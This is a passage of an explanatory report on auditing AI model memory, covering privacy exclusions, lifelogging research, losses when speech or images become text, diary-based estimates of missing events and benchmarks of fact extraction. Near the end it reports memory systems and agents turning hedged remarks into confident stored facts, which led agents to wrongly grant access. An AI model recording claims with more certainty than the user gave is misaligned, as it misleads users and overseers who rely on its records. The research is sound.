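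### Why the companies leave these subjects out

The case for the rules is just as serious. Anthropic says its fixed exclusions protect users' safety and privacy. A memory entry collects in a few lines what a user revealed over months, so a stranger who gets hold of it learns more in a minute than from an hour of reading the chats. The architect wouldn't be harmed if her email preferences leaked, but she could lose her home in Chicago if her immigration status did, and deleting the entry afterwards wouldn't help.

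TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that shared Claude chats appeared in Google Search in July. Those were conversations rather than memory entries, but they show that a private remark can end up in public search results.

Stored facts also reach more places as assistants take on more work. Claude now uses its memory in Cowork tasks as well as chats, and Google warns that Gemini may share details a user finds sensitive with other services to complete a task. An assistant that knew about the architect's application might mention it in an email to her landlord, so she might well prefer to explain her situation each time.

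Anthropic's fixed rule covers memory, however, and her old chats are stored separately. If she had left chat search on, Claude could still find a remark she made about her application in an ordinary conversation. The rule reduces the risk of an accidental mention by keeping the fact out of the short entries that Claude carries from chat to chat, but it doesn't delete what she typed.

### Where practice can depart from the rules

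Help pages describe what a company intends its software to store, but the software may store more or less than that. To leave out a sensitive topic, the software has to recognize it. A filter that catches "coeliac disease" might miss "I can't have bread any more". A policy can't show what was actually stored, but researchers can check the memories themselves. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, checked stored ChatGPT memories for health, religion and other protected subjects.

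A filter can also remove too much. If the architect is designing a clinic, her notes will often mention patients and wards, and the filter might misclassify the project as her own medical history. Permitted facts can also go missing for reasons unrelated to any rule. The published limits on who gets a feature can be wrong as well, as Keverenge's access to Gemini's memory summary showed.

Each row of the table is a prediction, and the architect can check most of them by reading her topic entries. If her immigration status is there, Claude has broken Anthropic's rule, and she may want to delete the entry before reading on. If her manager's name is missing, no rule in the table explains why.

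## Checking what never reaches the assistant

The architect may never have told Claude her manager's name. If she always typed "my boss", the software never received the name and so couldn't have dropped it. Such losses happen at capture, before any program selects what to keep. They occur when an event never comes up in a conversation, or when it does but part of what the user conveyed is lost as speech, a picture or a screen is converted to text.

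People mostly tell an assistant about things they want help with. The architect might ask how to answer a rude email from her landlord but never mention the friend who cooks for her every Thursday, because she doesn't need help with the dinners. A record built from her chats would contain more of her troubles than of her ordinary life. If she breaks a leg and asks who could bring her groceries, Claude won't know to suggest that friend.

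She can export her past conversations, but the export contains only what Claude received, so the friend is missing there too. To find what Claude never received, an auditor needs evidence from outside the assistant, such as her diary, calendar or phone photos.

### Lifelogging and the attempt to record everything

Lifelogging researchers hoped to prevent such omissions by recording a whole life automatically. The best-known project, MyLifeBits, began at Microsoft in 2001 with the computer engineer Gordon Bell as its main subject. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder write in *MyLifeBits* (2006) that it first stored documents, music and photos, and later added phone calls, room conversations, keystrokes and mouse clicks. In *Challenges in Using Lifetime Personal Information Stores*, they predicted that within five years a personal computer would be able to store everything its owner read, wrote and heard.

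The pictures came from SenseCam, a camera worn around the neck that takes a photo when its sensors detect a change in light or infrared radiation, or after 90 seconds without a change. In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) tested whether the camera helped people remember. Nineteen students wore it for eight hours a day on two days. It took an average of 643 automatic pictures a day, about one every 45 seconds, and the students took others by pressing a button. Days later, they wrote down what they remembered of each half-day, looked at ten pictures, and added anything that came back to them. For comparison days without the camera, they looked at another student's pictures.

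Students remembered more events when they looked at their own pictures than at another student's. The automatic pictures also worked better than the ones they had chosen to take, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. The comparison included only ten students, but it suggests that people are not especially good at picking out the moments they will need later, which is a reason not to rely on what a user thinks to mention.

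When those ten returned after four months, they remembered almost nothing of the days without the camera unless prompted. An auditor who asks a user in December what happened in August will probably get a short list too, so the outside record should date from the time of the events. Wearing the camera also made a day more memorable even before the students saw its pictures, partly because other people commented on the camera. Keeping a diary for an audit may likewise make a user's month unusual.

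Sellen and colleagues argued that such devices capture cues rather than experience. The cues may lead someone to relive an event or only to work out that it happened. Over the four months, the pictures stayed just as useful for working out what had happened, but their power to bring back the experience seemed to fade. An assistant has only the cues. From a photo of two plates on a table, it can infer that the architect ate with somebody, but not that they were making up after a quarrel.

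By 2010, critics of lifelogging were arguing that total recording was the wrong goal. Every set of sensors misses something, and few people outside the laboratories used the huge archives. The critics wanted designers to concentrate on where human memory fails, such as remembering to carry out a plan, and they noted that people sometimes want to forget. Samuels had given archivists much the same advice in the 1980s.

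### Recording devices in 2026

Companies now sell cheap versions of what Bell's colleagues had to build. Bee, a $50 pendant, records the sound around it and gives the wearer transcripts of the day's conversations (Forristal, *The hottest AI wearables and gadgets you should know about*, 2026). Another pendant, Omi, listens constantly and runs conversations through ChatGPT to build context about its owner. Plaud, which makes recorders for meetings and calls, has two million users, according to *Forget basic transcriptions* (Siddiqui, 2026). Meta bought the pendant maker Limitless in 2025 and plans to test its own always-on pendant in 2027 (Horsey, *What Meta's AI Pendant Always-on Audio Means for Your Daily Privacy*, 2026).

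Any of these could record the architect's Thursday dinners, but it would also record a friend who may not have agreed to it. A sound recorder misses a nod, a text message or the view from the table. Bee has a mute button, so an hour with no transcript may mean that nobody spoke or that the wearer muted it for privacy. Battery life also limits what gets recorded. Plaud is aiming for eight to 12 hours in its next device, which would leave at least a quarter of a 16-hour waking day unrecorded.

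Screen-logging tools have different limits. Microsoft Recall saves pictures of the screen at intervals on some Windows computers so the user can search them later. When Microsoft released it in 2025, it captured no sound, skipped private browsing windows in the main browsers, and tried to filter out passwords and card numbers. It could find the Thursday dinners only if the friends had arranged them on that computer.

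Camera glasses can add places, objects and faces. For *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam and Siam (2026) used AI glasses to record 52.9 hours of everyday activity, including video, speech, eye movements and position, and built 4,853 questions from the recordings. A product may keep far less than this research collection.

An assistant in a pair of glasses has to choose what to save before anyone asks about it. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, that covers this step. One of its tasks is tracking where objects are, such as a tool the wearer puts down while busy with something else. Another benchmark for first-person video, *EgoProbe* (2026), found that models could often give a general answer about an earlier event but not the specific detail.

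### What disappears when speech becomes text

An assistant may store only the words of a spoken conversation, even if the microphone picks up every sound. *VoiceLongMemEval* (Pahwa, Priye and Beedu, 2026) gives the example of a user who says a restaurant was "okay" in a flat voice that trails off into a sigh. Weeks later, she asks the assistant how she felt about the restaurant. Because the assistant has only a transcript, it tells her she found it okay.

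The researchers gave eight language models written conversations, with and without notes on how the user had spoken, and asked 316 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 14.5 percent right from the words alone and 56.1 percent with the notes. The first score is low partly because the researchers revised or dropped questions that a model could answer from the words. Random emotion labels also raised the scores somewhat, though far less than the real notes did, so some of the gain may not come from what the notes said.

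Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026), in *VoxMem*, tested 15 models that take sound as input. In one of their examples, two people who share an assistant have each talked to it about replacing a lamp, and one of them later asks what she said about it. The right answer depends on recognizing her voice. To check that their questions really required sound, the researchers gave one model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, either the audio or an exact transcript:

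| What the answer depends on | Correct with audio | Correct with transcript only |
|---|---|---|
| What someone said | 75.9% | 71.0% |
| Who said it | 69.8% | 10.3% |
| How they said it | 42.8% | 3.2% |
| Background sound | 28.6% | 0.8% |

Sethu and colleagues had discarded sound questions that a model could answer from the transcript, so the sharp drop in the last three rows is expected. For the same reason, an auditor can't use the table to estimate how often everyday questions depend on sound. The table does show that even a perfect transcript is nearly useless for the questions that do. Real transcripts also contain errors, and more of them for some groups of speakers than for others.

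Keeping the audio is not enough either. With histories of about ten minutes, the five commercial models often failed to use evidence that was in the recording. They averaged 56 percent on what people had said, 33 percent on who had said it, 20 percent on how they had said it, and 22 percent on background sound. An auditor who finds that an assistant has forgotten a tone of voice should therefore check whether the product kept the sound before calling it a gap in the record.

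Companies have a practical reason to store text anyway. In *Vox-Infinity* (2026), models recalled the content of long conversations better from transcripts than from audio. Audio worked better for questions about how something was said, where the model MiMo-Audio scored 40.3 percent with audio and 30.0 percent with text. *VoiceMem* (2026), which describes a memory system that works from sound, reports a wider difference. On three kinds of questions about sound, that system scored between 45 and 54 percent, while text-based memories scored between 3 and 27 percent.

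### What disappears when an image becomes a caption

In 2024 the technology reporter Franzen tried to get ChatGPT's memory to store images and found that it accepted only text. Many experimental systems today similarly store a caption, a short description written by software, in place of the picture. The caption "A living room with a grey sofa" is enough to answer a later question about which room the user photographed, but not about which of two grey sofas had the torn seam.

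*MemEye* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with 438 images and 371 questions, comparing memories that kept the images with memories that kept detailed captions. For questions about the general scene, captions did about as well. For questions that required telling one object or person from another, the best image memory scored 0.66 out of 1 and the best caption memory 0.45. For fine details such as color, texture or small print, the scores were 0.64 and 0.39. These scores come from questions about a single fact. When a scene had changed over several conversations, images had less of an advantage, because systems often retrieved an old picture and treated it as current.

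Captions have an advantage with long recordings. For *CapMem*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 33.7 hours of first-person video and had people write 1,000 questions about it. On videos longer than 20 minutes, ten of 12 models answered better from captions they had written for every 30 seconds than from the video itself. Models can take in only a limited number of frames at once, so captions let them cover more of the recording. But for six of the models, captions still led by an average of about three points on these videos when both methods used the same frames. On shorter videos, captions usually did worse. So storing text loses detail, but on a long day's recording it may lose less than a model would by skimming the video.

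Of these tests, *CUE-Mem* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering events a user never mentions. It uses conversation histories created for 20 invented users. Some facts about each user appear only in the background, as an object at the edge of several photos or a sound behind several voice messages, and nobody in the conversation refers to them. The questions are multiple choice with four options. Given the whole history as text, GPT-5.4-mini correctly answered 72.4 percent of questions about facts that were stated or prominently shown, but only 37.5 percent of those about background facts. It got 27.7 percent of the background questions right with no history.

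The captions were only part of the problem. People who read the history as text got 82.8 percent of the background questions right, so it still contained enough evidence for a careful reader to work out most of the answers. But more detailed captions did help. With another model, on questions that depended on images, switching from brief to detailed captions raised the average score on background facts from 26.9 to 46.4 percent. The detailed captions also made the systems more likely to answer questions that the history couldn't settle, and they increased the amount of text retrieved. One system retrieved about 7,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per question, compared with 1,900 for medium-length captions.

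These benchmarks all test experimental systems on prepared questions, and several use invented people and synthetic voices, so applying their results to the memories of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is an inference. They still give an auditor good reason to check whether an export includes the original images and sound. *Retrieved but Not Delivered* (2026) cites a test in which two leading models' scores on questions that depended on images fell below 2 percent once the researchers removed the images. An auditor with a text-only export would have much the same difficulty with such questions.

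### Estimating what is missing with a diary

None of these tools helps with the friend who cooks on Thursdays if she never appears in a photo, a recording or a message. The auditor can instead ask the user to keep a diary, then compare it with the assistant's memory. Before comparing them, the auditor removes anything that doesn't belong in the record, such as a secret the user chose to keep from the assistant, and any memory entry for an event that never happened. Suppose this leaves 40 events in the architect's diary for November and 25 in Claude's memory of the same month, with ten on both lists.

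The diary contains ten of the 25 events in memory, or 40 percent. If it also contains 40 percent of everything else that belongs in the record, then its 40 entries are 40 percent of the total, and the total is 100. The general rule is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the overlap:

40 × 25 / 10 = 100

Ecologists count fish in a lake this way. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. For the architect, the estimate fills in the part of this table that nobody can observe:

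| | In the diary | Not in the diary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Not in memory | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two lists together contain 55 different events. The other 45 are an estimate, and the auditor cannot say what they were. By this estimate, the memory covers 25 percent of all the events.

This arithmetic assumes that an event in the diary is no more likely than any other to be in the assistant's memory, which is doubtful because memorable events tend to get into both. A cousin's wedding fills a page of the diary and leads to a dozen chats about flights and presents, while a short talk with a neighbour may appear in neither. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, so the diary looks more complete than it is and the estimated total is too low.

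An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 180 events belonged in the record, 40 of them memorable. The diary has 20 of the memorable events and memory has 18, with nine in common. Of the 140 duller events, the diary has 20 and memory has seven, with one in common. The lists again contain 40 and 25 events and share ten, so the formula again gives a total of 100. The auditor therefore reports coverage of 25 percent when it is really 14 percent, so this bias also makes the assistant's memory look more complete than it is.

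Some evidence suggests that diaries favour memorable events. Sellen and colleagues cite research in which people forgot events much more slowly if they had chosen to write them down than if the events were recorded at random. The idea that an assistant's memory favours the same events is an inference from how people use it. The auditor can reduce the problem by having the architect's phone buzz at random times and asking her to note what is happening, which gives dull events a better chance of entering the diary. However, random prompts are more likely to catch long events than short ones, so she would probably still not record a two-minute call from her sister.

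The estimate can also be too high. Someone who confides in her diary and uses Claude only for work will have little overlap between the two. With four shared events instead of ten, the same lists would give a total of 250. Missed matches also raise the estimate. "Dinner with Ana" and "met a friend in Pilsen" may be the same evening, and if the auditor misses two matches out of ten, the estimate rises from 100 to 125. Even with perfect matching and no bias, an estimate based on ten shared events has a standard error of roughly 20 events from chance alone, so the result should be reported no more precisely than "about 100".

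If the user won't keep a diary, a calendar or photo roll can serve as the second list, though each has its own omissions. Calendars contain plans, including some that fell through, and photo rolls usually miss routine events such as dentist appointments. A call log would show that the sister rang for 40 minutes but not that she sounded frightened. The auditor should also check which apps the assistant can read. If Gemini draws on the user's calendar, the calendar is no longer an independent list, because its events have already reached the assistant.

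To capture tone and gesture, the diary needs an extra line about what the user meant. If the architect told Claude the restaurant was okay but actually hated it, she can note that the same day, and the auditor can later compare her note with the stored entry. She has to write it before seeing what Claude saved, or she may adjust her account to fit.

The diary can also show where events were lost. Thirty of the 40 events in the architect's diary are missing from Claude's memory, so the auditor searches the architect's chat export for each one. Suppose 18 don't appear there, and the architect hasn't connected any apps through which Claude could have learned of them. Those 18 never reached Claude, so better memory software would not have remembered them. The other 12 reached Claude in the architect's own words but were lost afterwards.

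## Measuring what is lost when conversations are summarized

Some of the 12 diary events that Claude received and then lost may never have entered its memory, and a later update or deletion may have removed others. An auditor can't observe this inside a commercial product, but researchers have tested open systems that write memories in a similar way. Most of their experiments compare how well systems answer questions, so some conclusions about omissions are inferred from those scores.

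### How software writes a memory

Systems that store facts mostly follow the same procedure, which Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out formally in *Rethinking How to Remember*:

1. Software splits the conversation into windows, such as one session or 40 turns.
2. It gives each window to a language model with a fixed prompt that asks for the facts worth keeping.
3. It compares each new fact with similar entries already in memory, then adds it, uses it to update an old entry, or ignores it as a repeat.
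4. It keeps the entries. Whatever the model did not turn into an entry drops out of memory.

Given a window *w* and the prompt *p*, the model φ produces the entries *E* = φ(*w*, *p*). It does this without the user's future question, *q*, which is used only at retrieval, when software searches *E* for the entries most similar to *q*.

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) print a typical extraction prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. The model must write all important facts as short statements that make sense on their own, and label each one as an event, preference, relationship, plan, personal detail or opinion. The prompt includes the warning that "missing a fact means it's lost forever".

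Suppose the architect writes, "Marta lands on the 14th and I'm picking her up, so move the site visit to the 16th." Memory already contains "Site visit on 14 November". The model extracts the new date, and the software changes the entry to "Site visit on 16 November". The new entry is accurate and useful, but it leaves out Marta and the reason the visit moved.

Losses like this are likely because the model chooses what to keep before anyone knows what the user will ask. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this "ahead-of-time" extraction in *Beyond Static Summarization*, and Booms called the same problem archival futurology. Longer sessions lose more because the summary stays roughly the same size. Most systems also read each window only once and never compare the entries with the conversation, so they don't correct omissions.

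### Coverage and correct answers

Suppose an auditor lists ten things from the architect's conversations that memory should contain. Memory has six entries from those conversations. Five match items on the list, and the sixth is wrong. Coverage is five out of ten, or 50 percent. Grounding, the share of entries supported by what the user said, is five out of six, or 83 percent.

The auditor then asks the assistant one question about each item on the list. Search finds four of the five stored facts, and the model uses all four correctly. It also guesses two of the five missing facts. The share of correct answers is:

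0.5 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

The first part multiplies coverage by the share of stored facts that search finds and the share of those that the model uses correctly. The second part adds the lucky guesses. The assistant gets 60 percent of the questions right with half the facts missing from its record. If search also found the fifth stored fact, the score would rise to 70 percent with no change to the record. Researchers can therefore use a score on questions to measure what the writing step lost only if they hold everything else constant.

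### Early tests of ChatGPT and Coze

The benchmark LongMemEval, released in 2024, included one of the first comparisons of memory in commercial assistants (summarized in *KV-LTM*, Kfir and Kfir 2026). The test had 97 questions about chat histories of three to six sessions. GPT-4o got 91.8 percent right when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT, running the same model but relying on its memory, got 57.7 percent, and Coze, a chatbot platform from ByteDance, got 33.0 percent.

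LongMemEval also examined the causes of the errors. ChatGPT generally recorded the evidence early on but often altered it when later compressing the history. Most of Coze's errors came from recording nothing from some sessions. Kfir and Kfir warn that the scores compare whole products and don't isolate the cause. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's memory system, so the numbers no longer describe the product. Distinguishing the two errors is still useful because an auditor who checks memory the day after a conversation would catch Coze's but might miss ChatGPT's.

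### Swapping extracted facts for the original words

*Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) isolated the writing step by comparing two versions of one question-answering system that differed only in what they stored. One version kept the conversation word for word, in passages of about 512 characters. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read 40 turns at a time and extracted facts, decisions, events and relationships, each with a short quotation. Both versions used the same search software and answered with GPT-4o.

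The first test used 699 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of ten long conversations between pairs of invented people:

| What the system could draw on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 59.9% |
| Passages in the original words | 43.9% |
| Passages plus extracted facts | 42.5% |
| Extracted facts | 28.0% |
| A rolling summary and the last five turns | 5.7% |

LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, each with a history of about 115,000 tokens. Using the original passages gave a score of 67.4 percent, compared with 45.4 percent for the extracted facts.

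An tested several other explanations for the gap. The passages gave the model nearly twice as much text as the facts did, but supplying more facts raised the score for facts on LoCoMo only to 29.2 percent. When Claude did both the extraction and the answering, passages still scored higher, at 53.9 percent compared with 33.2 percent for facts. A version that kept single sentences word for word scored between the two, which suggests that about 40 percent of the gap came from cutting the text into small pieces and most of the rest from rewriting it.

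But keeping the original words was not enough by itself. A simpler system that also stored passages but had weaker search scored only 27.6 percent on LoCoMo, about the same as the extracted facts. On LongMemEval-S, it scored 64.2 percent.

These are still scores on questions, so An also examined the stored facts directly. The passages version correctly answered 147 questions that a facts version missed. A language model first checked whether the original evidence was enough to answer each of them, which left 115 questions. It then judged whether anything in the facts version's memory was enough. It found an adequate extracted fact for five questions. For another 25, the answer survived only in raw conversation that the software had copied alongside a fact. It found nothing adequate for the other 85.

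In most of these cases, then, the answer was missing from the extracted facts, so better search would not have helped. The judge saw at most 20 stored items per question, so it may have overlooked some. The sample also contains only questions that the facts version got wrong, so it can't show what share of all facts the extraction lost.

### Counting the omissions directly

HaluMem, another benchmark, lists what a memory should contain, so researchers can count omissions directly. The version that Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) used in *TrustMem* has 20 invented users, 30,073 turns of conversation and 14,948 listed items.

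*Beyond Static Summarization*, by Yang and colleagues, introduces ProMem, a system that checks for omissions when it writes a memory. One model drafts the memory in the usual way. Another separately groups the conversation by topic and lists the events in each group. Software then scores how similar each event is in meaning to every entry in the draft. If no entry scores above 0.6 for an event, the software treats the event as missing and adds it to the draft.

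The researchers' name for coverage is "memory integrity". Their results on HaluMem, with those of several other memory systems, were:

| System | Coverage | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Memobase | 14.6% | 35.3% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 54.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 53.0% |
| Extraction in a single pass | 54.0% | 50.6% |
| ProMem without the completeness check | 69.5% | 58.5% |
| ProMem | 81.4% | 63.4% |
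| MemOS | 84.8% | 67.2% |

The check raised ProMem's coverage by 12 points. In a separate count of 682 events, it found 80 missing from a draft by GPT-4o-mini and 114 missing from one by a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. But the check depends on the second reading, so if both models skip a half-sentence about a sister, it will still be left out.

The table also shows that systems that store more of the listed items don't always answer more questions correctly. Single-pass extraction stored more of the items than Mem0 or Supermemory but answered fewer questions correctly. Memobase stored only about one item in seven but answered more than a third of the questions correctly.

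In *TrustMem*, a language model checks for three errors each time the system adds, revises or removes a memory entry. Omission means that important information from the new text is missing from memory. In one example, a system given a passage about the Norwegian band Emperor recorded who founded it and when, but left out its split in 2001 and its later reunions. Corruption means that memory distorts a fact, as when a system moved Voltaire from the 18th century to the 17th. Hallucination means that an entry has no support. One system read a list of sample voice commands and recorded that the user had added an email address and checked a share price.

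Omission was by far the most common error. Yang and colleagues report a major omission in 8.08 percent of TrustMem's updates, corruption in 0.14 percent and hallucination in 0.01 percent. TrustMem's omission rate was 40 percent below that of the best competing system (about 13.5 percent). These figures measure the share of updates with an error, not the share of facts lost. Most of the test material was documents and task examples, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a system forgets something from a user's life.

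HaluMem comes closer to that and shows the same imbalance. When a user's circumstances changed, Mem0 failed to make 74.0 percent of the updates it should have made, but only 0.45 percent of its updates were hallucinations. An auditor who looks for mistakes in the stored entries is therefore checking for the rarer failure. The results of such a check can be misleading. AtomMem, another system in the comparison, scored 87.5 percent for the accuracy of its extracted memories but had recorded only 0.28 percent of the listed items.

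Longer sessions make omissions more likely. Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Memory Construction* that a session in LongMemEval averages about 2,100 tokens, while real requests to language models now average more than 5,400. To imitate longer use, they joined LongMemEval sessions before giving them to Mem0. As they joined more sessions, Mem0 stored fewer entries and less text overall, and it answered fewer questions correctly. Much of the evidence for the answers was partly or wholly missing from memory.

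The researchers were arguing for their own system, which keeps the original conversations, and joined sessions may change subject more abruptly than one long real chat. Still, the result suggests that a user who keeps a single chat open for weeks may lose more than one who starts a new chat for each subject, which an auditor can check.

Kfir and Kfir cite an experiment in which compressing 2,000 facts to about a thirty-seventh of their length made 60 percent of them unrecoverable. Compressing a summary again can cause further losses. In another part of the experiment, three rounds of compression lost 54 percent of a project's constraints.

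### What kinds of information go missing

Small qualifying words disappear easily. An gives the example of a programmer who says, "Please use type hints everywhere." A summary that records this as "prefers type hints" keeps the subject but turns a firm rule into a preference. In a test with facts planted in invented conversations, a rolling summary reproduced the exact detail 14 percent of the time, compared with about 91 percent for stored passages. Sun and colleagues found that extracted facts lost 14.5 percent more of the wording of the correct answers than the original dialogue did. In one of their cases, the missing word was "trans", which is part of who the person is, but an auditor who counts topics would still mark the entry as present.

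Dates often depend on information outside the sentence. "I saw her yesterday" gives a date only if the system also knows when the user wrote it. A stored passage can carry the date of its session, but an extracted fact has a date only if the model worked it out. In An's LoCoMo test, the gap between passages and extracted facts was 19 points on questions about time, compared with about 13 on the other two types in the main test. The extractor also tended to skip casual references such as "last Tuesday".

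It is less clear whether facts from the middle of a session are more likely to be lost. This seems plausible, because language models often use the middle of a long text less well than its beginning and end. But Cai and colleagues show only that more is lost from longer inputs, and none of these experiments reports losses by position. An auditor would have to test this by placing similar facts at the start, middle and end of otherwise identical conversations.

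A memory system can keep facts but lose the links between them. In one HaluMem conversation, Sarah Garcia is becoming a senior manager at Oracle, and her friends Matthew and Linda support her through the change. Mem0's entry correctly recorded that she was moving to the new job, but it left out Matthew and Linda and what they did for her. When asked what part her social network had played, the system could answer only that it had been a positive influence.

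Checking a memory against a list of separate facts can miss the loss of links between events. When Yang and colleagues removed these links from ProMem's memory, coverage fell only from 81.4 to 81.2 percent, but correct answers fell from 63.4 to 61.1 percent. If the reason for an event matters, the auditor should list the reason as a separate item.

Phrases that refer back to something said earlier cause a related problem. In one of their examples, a user mentions extreme sports and then talks about "these activities". An extractor that copies the second phrase without working out what it refers to produces an unusable entry. An also found that extractors tended to miss feelings, personal facts that a speaker only implied, and negative statements, such as what somebody does not want. This list comes from reading failed cases, so it doesn't show which omission is most common.

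### How "maybe" becomes a fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) studied how software drops hedges like the one about the sister's illness. In the test, someone casually mentions that Alice, an invented employee, has been promoted to "admin", a role with wide access to a computer system. Kwon tried five phrasings of the remark with two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, and both turned all five into flat statements that Alice was an admin. A control system that stored each turn word for word kept the tentative phrasing every time.

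Changing the extraction model made little difference. Kwon tried four models with Mem0, and each removed the hedge from at least four of the five phrasings. So the loss seems to come more from the instruction to extract facts than from any one model.

Some hedges survived better than others. Zep, a product that stores facts as a network of dated links, did not turn "probably an admin" into a firm fact for any of 12 invented people. But it turned rumours into facts for 11 of them, and it dropped the words showing that a claim came from someone else for all 12. If Zep treats family news the same way, it may keep "she's probably fine" but shorten "Mum says the tests look bad" to "the tests look bad".

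A hedged remark can also go out of date. In some of Kwon's test conversations, Alice was promoted, but the company later reversed the promotion in a session the memory system never received. Mem0 and LangMem still described her as promoted, with nothing to show that the information was old. When the correction came in the same conversation, both products changed the entry. The same problem could arise in the sister's case, because good news from a hospital often arrives by phone and the assistant may never receive it.

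Kwon then gave the memories to AI agents that decided whether to grant Alice access, and the wording affected their decisions. The agents generally acted on confident statements, whatever their source, and were much more cautious about statements containing "probably". However, most treated "reportedly" much like a plain fact. When Kwon instructed the extraction model to preserve the user's level of certainty, wrongful approvals fell from 45 to 10 percent, and the memories still included the remark in all five cases.

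Kwon designed these scenarios to expose the failure, so they don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more models and situations, with 1,600 scripted tasks run on 16 models, including GPT-6-Sol, and two kinds of software that let an agent write its own notes. In each task, a user puts forward a claim, anything from a passing opinion to a rule for future work. In 38.8 percent of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. The researchers chose the claims to study whether agents go along with users, so that percentage isn't a rate for everyday remarks either.

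Coverage is harder to measure when a summary drops hedges. If the auditor's list contains "sister may be ill" and the memory contains "sister is ill", a generous marker would count the item as present. It is safer to mark the subject and the degree of certainty separately, so that the mention of the sister counts as covered but the missing "may" counts as a loss.

### The case for extracting facts

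Extraction has advantages. Sun and colleagues found that a system searching extracted facts located the relevant evidence more reliably than one searching the full conversation. A search for "career" in raw text brings up every passing mention of a job, while an extracted fact may combine several remarks into one clear statement. In An's experiment, the system was also better at declining to answer 446 LoCoMo questions that had no valid answer. It correctly declined 15.0 percent of them when using extracted facts, compared with 6.5 percent when using the original passages. Both rates are poor, and An attributes the difference to the extracted facts giving the system less material to answer from.

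The savings depend on which costs a researcher counts. An spent $2.33 answering the 699 LoCoMo questions from extracted facts and $3.84 answering them from passages. The facts produced fewer correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was almost the same, at $11.90 for facts and $12.50 for passages. Building the memory can also be expensive. Cai and colleagues calculate that, for a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the models had to read twice that many tokens to build a memory with Mem0, nine times as many with a system called MemU and 21 times as many with one called A-Mem.

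Summarized memory can even score higher than reading the full conversation history. In a comparison by Zep's own developers, cited by Kfir and Kfir, Zep scored 71.2 percent on LongMemEval-S, while GPT-4o with the full history scored 60.2 percent. Zep keeps the original messages along with the facts it extracts, so the higher score can't be credited to extraction alone.

Yuan and colleagues argue that retrieval is a bigger problem than storage. They combined three ways of storing LoCoMo conversations with three ways of searching them. Average accuracy ranged from 57.1 percent with keyword search to 77.2 percent with the best search. They report that the choice of storage had a smaller effect of three to eight points, although their results show a 13-point difference under keyword search.

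They count an answer as a retrieval failure even if memory never contained the fact, so their count can include errors from the writing step as well as from search. Comparing the results with those of the version that stored the raw conversation is a rough way to separate the two, since that version left nothing out. With the best search, retrieval failures occurred on 11.4 percent of questions when memory held the raw conversation and 15.1 percent when it held extracted facts. If search worked equally well in both, the writing step would account for only the extra 3.7 points, and search would account for the rest.

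Yuan and colleagues found a much smaller loss than An did. Both studies report results for the same LoCoMo question types, 1,540 questions in all. An's scores were 65.1 percent with original passages and 39.7 percent with extracted facts, a gap of 25 points. Yuan and colleagues' gap was between four and ten points, depending on the search method. They used a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and told it to include every meaningful detail, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which change mattered. Extracted facts scored lower in both studies, and the size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on how the extraction is done. An auditor can't assume that either gap applies to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

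### What invented conversations can show

Researchers use invented conversations because they know exactly what each one contains. They can give the same text to ten memory systems, check every entry against a list, and change one detail at a time, all without exposing anyone's private life. This makes comparisons between systems fairly trustworthy. The kinds of loss that researchers report are also believable, because they can point to the sentence a system dropped.

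The rates are harder to apply to real people. In LoCoMo and LongMemEval, people wrote the questions, but machines generated the conversations, which people then checked. Real users may repeat an important fact in many chats, which gives software more chances to record it. They also contradict themselves, leave out names and mention serious things while asking about something else, which makes facts harder to record correctly. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for real users.

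Clearly stated test facts can favour extraction in particular. For another test, An wrote conversations in which each planted fact was a single clear statement of a type the extractor had been told to look for. On questions that combined several of these facts, the extracted version passed 81 percent of the time and the passages version about 25 percent, whereas the passages version had done better on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S. An auditor who tells a test account "My sister's name is Clara" may get a perfect result from a system that would fail to save the name if Clara came up only as the reason for changing a flight.

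Another limitation is that a benchmark's makers decide what is worth remembering when they write the lists. The architect might care more about why Marta was visiting than about the new date of the site visit.

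## Comparing stored memories with the conversations behind them

An auditor can avoid relying on invented conversations by comparing a real user's downloaded chats with the memories the assistant stored. Two research groups have collected such downloads from volunteers. Both studied whether ChatGPT's memory threatens users' privacy, so any conclusions about omissions must be inferred from their figures.

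### Getting the chats and the memory

A ChatGPT user can request her data under "Data controls" in the settings or through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for an export requested in the settings expires after 24 hours. The download contains her conversations in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and a viewer for searching them in a browser. An export can't recover deleted chats. Business and Enterprise users have to ask whoever runs their workspace for their data.

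Article 15(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company processes about them. Volunteers can request their own files and donate them to researchers, who use them to study a product without the company's help.

ChatGPT's saved memories have become harder to get than its chats. Exports used to show each memory at the point in the conversation where ChatGPT wrote it, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the researchers could no longer find memory entries in an export. An auditor now has to copy the memory summary by hand, preferably on the day of the export request, so that the summary and the chats cover the same period.

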